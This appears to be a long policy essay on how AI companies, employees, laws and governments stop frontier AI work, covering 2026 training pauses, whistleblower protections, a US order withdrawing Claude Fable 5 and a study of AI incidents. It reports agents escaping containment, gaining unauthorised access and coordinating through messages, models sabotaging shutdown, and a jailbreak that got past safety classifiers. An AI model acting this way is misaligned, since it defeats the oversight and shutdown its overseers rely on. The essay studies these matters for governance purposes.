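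The framework didn't clearly require the pause. It calls for extra safeguards on any model that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level, but OpenAI could in principle have added them while training continued. Before restarting, the company wanted better isolation of its training systems, wider monitoring and stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

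OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after the research model escaped to the internet. The thresholds were of little help because they measure what a model can do, and the failure was in the system meant to contain it. The framework has a rule for safeguards that don't work as expected, but it only requires OpenAI to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the pause went well beyond what the rule required. OpenAI based the 1 October restart on tests in which AI agents tried to escape, which were more relevant than another measurement of the models' abilities would have been.

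Also in late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that researchers at the company had voiced safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The researchers escalated their concern and the people with authority over the release acted on it, which is what Thiokol's engineers had hoped for in 1986. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model at the High level or above, so it may well have obliged the company to wait. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

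Toner thought delaying the model was a good decision. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, she said there was no settled science of how to develop AI safely, so all the companies were "kind of improvising as they go". This is a reason to keep some judgment in the process, because nobody can write a rule requiring a test that hasn't been invented. But a company that decides when to stop as it goes can also make up its own conditions for resuming.

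### Anthropic's summer pauses

In mid-August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its work.

Anthropic announced in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also suspended its riskiest reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. Some of these pauses were probably already under way when it published the report. They don't strictly contradict the report, because suspending certain tasks isn't the same as pausing a whole model, but outsiders would have understood the report better if they had known about them.

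Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training because it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Neither that article nor Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) names the person who ordered the pauses or mentions a written threshold that required them. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Training in the remaining environments was still paused, pending manual review or better monitoring tools.

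Anthropic made a more formal rule for its staff. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave security work to some researchers who normally handled pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The rule removes some of the pressure to restart, since people can't go back to building products just because a deadline is near, but it works only if the criteria are hard to meet without improving security.

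Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Toner argued on X that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set a fixed delay. These views are compatible if the standards exist before the pause begins and someone outside the company can check them, because otherwise the company decides how much time is enough based on how long it can wait.

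### A speed limit of 14 days

Amodei set out his own plan in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive, and that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. No threshold seems to have required it either. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic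 had also delayed its own staff's full use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models.

Stopping before training begins leaves no half-finished model to look after, takes nothing away from customers, and frees staff to work on other things. Amodei said that more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems had been found and fixed. The company was also building new computer systems to make its models harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

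The restart decision is less well defined. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A set date is better than an open-ended promise, but Anthropic will judge its own progress. By then it will have been a public company for less than two months, and its shareholders may be impatient.

Shareholders don't seem to mind the delay so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's rise can't show whether investors liked the delay, since the shares had been falling and other news may have affected the price. But it is some evidence that slowing down doesn't always lower a company's share price.

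Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei, who wants to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose that Anthropic finished such a model every 120 days and put each one to work on the next immediately. If all research stopped during the wait, the effect on the length of the cycle would be:

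| Waiting period | Length of cycle | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | – |
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75% |

The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. The fourteen days would therefore serve more to allow inspection than to slow research. That could still be useful, since two weeks of testing might expose a model's strange behavior before the model has influenced its successor. The rule also leaves little room for argument once the fourteen days begin, although somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

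Amodei still opposes a general halt. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards for companies and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The limits would change as safety improved. If companies agreed on such limits, each would have less reason to fear that being careful would make it fall behind.

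### Evaluators inside the company

For all these pauses, outsiders rely on the company's own account of what it stopped and why it restarted. Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", so that they could read internal documents and judge a company's safety practices for themselves. Such access would go further than METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which OpenAI set the questions and supplied the data.

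In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and in November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought help from AI accounted for much of the increase. The estimate is useful evidence for deciding how urgent a slowdown is, and an outsider without access could hardly have produced it.

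An evaluator with access who finds a serious problem can tell the company's leaders and perhaps the public, but can't stop the company from going ahead. Toner points out that evaluators who work under a voluntary arrangement are "a little bit at the mercy of the company", because it can restrict what they see or end the arrangement. She thinks that governments should at least certify evaluators, as they do in some other industries, and protect their access by law. In his second essay, Amodei goes further and calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license. He also proposes blocking the training or release of models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities, which would let somebody other than the company stop a project.

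## AI company employees who object

Outside evaluators see only what a company lets them see, but employees work with the models every day. At OpenAI, some employees saw the agents' message board nearly two months before the company realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An employee who thinks a project is unsafe can try to halt it, report the problem, refuse to work on it, go to a regulator, speak publicly or resign. Companies' published policies mostly cover internal reporting, and the law mainly protects people who go to the authorities.

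### Halting, reporting or refusing

By the end of November 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have publicly given every employee stop authority. OpenAI has come closest, because any on-call employee who receives one of its most severe security alerts may end the experiment immediately. An engineer who is not on call and notices something odd in a training log would have to persuade someone who is.

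Reporting a problem is easier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach through the company's 2024 policy on raising concerns. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Like NASA's dissent procedure, these are forms of escalation, so the work can continue while somebody considers the complaint. They also work best when the company has broken one of its own rules, and the staff who left the June evaluation running may not have broken any.

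The law gives limited protection to employees who refuse assigned work. In Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), a case that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, the US Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen after a colleague fell through it and died. An AI engineer who objects usually fears for other people, so the rule probably wouldn't protect her. California also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. That might cover an engineer whose manager told her to ignore the company's published safety framework, since state law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Even if the law protected her, the company could continue the project by giving her work to someone else.

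### Going to a regulator or to the public

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and update them monthly on the investigation.

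California's SB 53 is better than ordinary whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, because much of what worries AI researchers is legal. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably protected, but one who trains them may not be, even if she is the first to see the danger.

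The danger also has to be specific. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that similar wording in the federal law covering government contractors could be hard to satisfy when experts disagree so much about the risks of AI. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The OpenAI team that saw agents leaving one another messages in May could have met that test, but would have had trouble arguing that the messages were about to cause a billion dollars of damage.

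The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). LegisLetter's *S. 1792* adds that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

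In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, somebody will have to introduce it again.

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's protections. As introduced in July 2026, it would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It isn't clear whether it would replace SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which are part of California's labour code. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that the same author was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws.

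SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company, in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Confidentiality agreements remain in place, so an employee may be free to say that the company is being reckless but not to publish the test result that convinced her.

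Any employee may resign, and California won't enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The main cost of leaving is usually money, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares that employees receive only if they stay long enough.

### Letting anyone halt a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 proposal would give employees much more power than any of these companies has given them. She designed it for a single US government project to build human-level AI, but much of it could work in a company. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected that continuing would create an extreme and imminent danger. For example, they might have seen the model try to break out of its training environment or manipulate the people supervising it.

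The employee would go to a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns as the contact. During their turn, they would stay away from the model in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it.

The employee would then have to escalate, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests might mean sending a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior government official a few hours later. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. If the problem was still unresolved, the board would decide whether to restart.

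This would probably cause many needless halts. If a project had 1,000 technical staff, and each needlessly halted the main run once every ten years, there would be 100 such halts a year, or about two a week. The project would lose about 1% of its training time if each halt lasted an hour, and 27% if each lasted a day. The proposal is therefore practical only if somebody reviews each halt quickly. Toyota can let its workers pull the cord so often for much the same reason.

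Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could use the right to halt a run. She offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to answer soon. She considers immediate authority safer, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within minutes. Sabotage seems a fairly weak objection. A spy who halted a run would delay it by an hour and attract attention, but could do more harm by quietly stealing the model. The single contact is a bigger weakness, because if that person is asleep or unwilling to act, nobody can stop the run. A project could fix this by having two people on duty, either of whom could halt the run.

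Competition is a more serious problem for a company than for the project Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind, which would have no domestic rivals. An hour's pause makes no difference to a company's competitive position, so it could give every employee the right to start one. But a company might lose its lead if it paused for several months, and the leaders who worry about competitors would be the ones deciding whether to do so. The proposal makes it easier for a junior engineer to start a pause but does little to help the board continue it.

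Ambiguous behaviour is probably the hardest test of a right to halt work. Such a right wouldn't have helped OpenAI's responders during the June evaluation unless they thought the danger was serious. Supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to halt work but didn't use it before the blowout.

An hour may also be too short to find out what a model is doing. The METR and Redwood investigators needed days at OpenAI, even with an AI system helping them read. After an hour, reviewers might know little more than the engineer who stopped the run. The proposal is ambiguous about what should happen if they can't decide. It requires senior approval to extend a pause, which suggests that the run would otherwise resume. But it also says that the technical team should present the board with a safety case before training resumes. The second rule is much safer, though it would make every false alarm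 expensive. A sensible compromise would be to restart after an hour only if a reviewer can explain what the engineer saw, and otherwise to require a safety case.

Hastings-Woodhouse also warns against rushing to patch the bad behaviour. Training a model not to do something can teach it to hide it, so a run might look safe to restart when the problem has only become harder to detect.

For concerns that are serious but not urgent, she recommends a procedure based on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the disagreement. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case, and can appeal if they lose. Anonymity would be harder to keep in an AI company, where perhaps five people understand a particular problem and everyone knows which of them has raised concerns.

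### From a right to warn to a call to slow down

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left the company in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

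That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, they wrote that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" wouldn't change this. They asked companies to allow criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and let staff go public if those channels failed. The companies have since done more to allow criticism and anonymous reporting than to let staff go public.

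In July 2026 a much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI safety researcher Jasmine Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of everyone working at frontier developers.

If she was right, a remarkable share of an industry was asking for restrictions on its own work. The share was still far below the more than 90% of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023 and got Sam Altman reinstated within days. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" weren't threatening to leave, and they were asking a government to act. Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing in September. By then the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public and another resignation had drawn enormous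 attention, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to their endorsements.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

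Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares. This makes it harder to argue that he was exaggerating its technology to raise the company's value. His short time there also means he had seen fairly little of how Anthropic makes decisions. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He expected it would have to cut corners as the race got closer.

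A report to a regulator would probably have achieved very little, because the employee wasn't accusing Anthropic of breaking a rule. SB 53 might not have protected him anyway, since his job was to make models more capable. He objected to the whole project, and going public may be the only approach likely to work for that kind of objection.

Anthropic didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also quotes him as saying that current models were not an extinction threat and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

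Managers rarely agree in public with someone who has just accused their company of recklessness. Anthropic evidently allows its staff to speak freely on this subject. But a company can tolerate criticism without changing its plans, and although Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, only Coxon left. Four days later Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but the essay contained detailed proposals and had probably been in preparation for longer than that.

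### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, another OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that it let him say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed him along with Wang and their colleague Mikita Balesni.

Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on the value of reading a model's written reasoning, which can reveal misbehaviour. By the summer of 2026, they worried that companies would adopt new model designs that wrote down less of their reasoning. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs and discussed it with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. He says the company also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation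 of the Hugging Face attack, which Greenblatt worked on.

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Greenblatt. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation.

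OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It said their use of Signal wasn't approved, but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. All three say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'*, 2026). Wang said the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported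 it herself. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and even Anthropic, which has promised METR wide access, tells employees not to share details of how its models are designed. A company also can't check what somebody sent in disappearing messages. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent critics together and gave the public no specific example of wrongdoing.

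There had been earlier disputes of this kind. OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. A few disputed cases don't establish a pattern of retaliation, especially since safety researchers can also break company rules.

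The effect on other employees may be much the same whether OpenAI was right or wrong, because they can't tell either. The worker in an earlier example, who would lose 1 unit for a needless stop and 10 for an accident, was better off speaking up whenever the risk of an accident was above about 9%. Now suppose that losing her job would cost her 100 units, and that the dismissals make her think there is a 4% chance of losing it if she raises a false alarm. A needless objection now costs her 5 units on average, and she will stay quiet unless the risk of an accident is above

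5 / (5 + 10) ≈ 33%.

Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. His evidence is secondhand and he has an obvious interest in the dispute, but employees who weigh the risk of dismissal could be expected to feel this way. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving dismissed employees its reasons in writing and letting someone independent review them. Korbak has made a simpler request, that companies set clear rules on what staff may tell auditors. Such rules would also make it easier for a company to dismiss someone who broke them.

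On 8 October the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said it strongly supported their requests on open discussion and safety auditing, and the next day defended the dismissals. OpenAI may adopt some of the policies the researchers wanted without rehiring them.

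### David Robinson's argument about culture

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. After resigning in 2026, he argued in The Atlantic that the company wasn't nearly careful enough, and that people needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" at its culture.

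He objected mainly to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thinks this is no longer acceptable for models this powerful. People Matters reports that he wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to.

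That reply is true, since OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But both pauses came after agents had escaped, so Robinson could reasonably count them as further examples of fixing problems once they appear.

Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. If Leike was right, even that specific promise had made little difference, because the people allocating the computing power had other priorities.

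However, much of what Robinson admires in other industries consists of rules. Airports have rules on how far apart aircraft must stay, and a nuclear plant can lose its licence if it ignores its regulator. The people who work there may be naturally careful, but they have also spent years following procedures that make carelessness difficult. Good rules might create the culture Robinson wants.

Testing whether culture matters more than particular rules would require changing one while keeping the other the same. The experiment in which a surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others came close. It is good evidence that a leader's manner matters, but it doesn't compare manner with rules. OpenAI's record offers some evidence against the claim that culture matters more. In June, its staff let an evaluation continue after seeing agents misbehave. In September, under new rules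 and with better monitoring, an employee ended a run within a few hours. The company's culture is unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

A large AI company could test Robinson's claim more directly. It could first ask the members of each team, anonymously, whether they would expect trouble for halting a run that turned out to be safe. The survey would have to come first because after an accident it is easy to decide that the culture was bad. The company could then plant the same warning signs in every team's work and count how many people acted on them. If teams under identical rules behaved very differently, and the survey results had predicted which would do best, Robinson would have a strong case. If most teams missed the signs until the company changed a rule, and most caught them afterward, the rule would matter more.

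## A government order to withdraw a model, and the law on stopping AI

A company's own rules and culture matter less when someone outside it can order a stop. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that the company wanted to keep selling. The government gave almost no explanation and followed no published procedure. No US law on AI specified who could order such a stop or when. Two bills introduced in Congress in July would do so, and the European Commission gained its own powers in August.

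### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Fable's main extra protection was a set of classifiers that detected requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and sent them to a weaker model. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have had something close to Mythos.

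At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. The directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

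The letter cited national security but didn't describe the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

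These are reasonable objections, though Anthropic was judging its own product within hours of having to withdraw it. A demonstration that finds only minor flaws doesn't show that the same technique would fail on more serious ones. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was needed.

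By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. After Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak officials had seen, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Perez points out that this restart depended on evidence, which few AI laws require. However, the classifier dealt with a known jailbreak, and nobody published a standard it had to meet. OpenAI's repairs a week later similarly fixed only the flaw the company had found.

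### How much discretion officials should have

The government had already been influencing releases informally. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes an earlier White House request that Anthropic not give more customers access to Mythos. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but refusing risked worsening a bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In late June OpenAI, under protest, delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order signed a week before the Fable directive had stated expressly that it did not create a licensing requirement for new models.

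There is a good case for letting officials act anyway. They may have intelligence they can't share, and no one could have written a threshold in advance for this jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious financial interest in keeping Fable available. Anthropic and its customers would lose a few weeks if the withdrawal were a mistake, but nobody could undo an attack that Fable had helped someone carry out.

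But the same freedom makes mistakes hard to detect. The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary had called its chief executive "an ideological lunatic". There is no evidence that this hostility led to the directive, but nobody can rule it out without published grounds. Transformer adds that Trump's supporters may regret such broad discretion if a Democrat inherits it.

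Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem, because they restrict foreigners and an American could have used the same jailbreak. An order aimed at the jailbreak itself might have required Anthropic to block certain requests until it had a fix, and let the cyber-defenders keep their access to Mythos.

Officials can act quickly and still follow a procedure, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. The agency used a power given to it by statute and published the order, which took effect at once but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. A clear power doesn't guarantee a prompt decision, though, since China and Europe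 had grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

Courts can check this kind of power, but not always effectively. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the suspension and issued another with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his order covered only the first suspension.

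### What Perez means by a law of stop

Perez, a law professor, thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. He argues that the law has to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because it has a stop button, anyone may press it, and anyone can see that a person is trapped.

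Deciding whose assessment to rely on is separate from deciding who has the authority to act. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit could order one. Workers who can't stop the plant can therefore still provide evidence for stopping it. In the dispute over Fable, Anthropic could cut off access within hours, but the company and the government disagreed about whose assessment of the jailbreak should prevail.

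A system can also remain dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut down the engine, following the railway's instructions. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and with it off, the pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Switching off an AI agent may likewise leave in place its scheduled tasks and the instructions it has already sent to other systems.

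Perez treats AI agents as the hardest case because control over them is divided. The developer, the business using the agent and the cloud provider can each halt only part of the system. The agent may also resist being shut down. In one experiment he describes, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Researchers designed those trials to provoke resistance. In a benchmark of more ordinary situations, the rate was about 16%.

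Agents can also be too obedient. One obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges. Stopping an agent by command therefore requires some way to check who sent the command.

Perez points out that a model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, and someone can stop that software by cancelling a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. Summer Yue did roughly this to stop her agent. The method fails if the agent has obtained other passwords, as OpenAI's agents had in July.

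### Eight in ten incidents without a stop

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. He examined 1,400 incidents and left out 187 in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), nothing stopped the system.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations withdrew systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered stops in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical mechanism inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

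In 340 of the cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez called the gap legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and technical if somebody would first have had to build the means.

| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share legal |
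|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The risk scores that judges used in the Loomis case are an example of a legal gap. Courts could simply have stopped using them, but nobody was responsible for reviewing the tool and withdrawing it. The security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016 is an example of a technical gap, because it had no system that could recognise the danger in time.

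Only 14% of the gaps for agents were legal, so new legal powers would do little about the systems that most worry AI safety researchers unless the law also made developers build ways to stop them. But only 120 of the incidents involved agents, and Perez found just two cases of a system resisting a stop.

### How far to trust the numbers

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first classified every incident without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had registered after previewing 200 incidents but before applying them to the whole set. He decided the hardest cases himself.

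The models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they were right. Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole study is probably lower.

The database is also a poor guide to how often people stop AI systems in general. If an engineer notices a fault and switches a system off before it hurts anyone, the incident may never reach the news. Many harms were over before anybody could have intervened. Under his rules, Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop, so he records no stop for the mall robot, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. Yet he does count Uber's suspension of its test cars after Elaine Herzberg's death, which seems inconsistent.

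The split between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result. There is no figure for how often the two models agreed on it, and Perez chose to treat deepfakes and similar material on online platforms as legal gaps. He acknowledges that reliably screening such material beforehand isn't technically possible, so another researcher might have called many of these gaps technical. Reclassifying all 236 legal gaps involving informational harm as technical would be extreme, but it would lower the overall legal share from 80% to 43%. The contrast between physical and economic harms is more convincing because it is so large.

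### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez also surveyed forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could restart. American state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks and don't give anyone the power to halt a running system.

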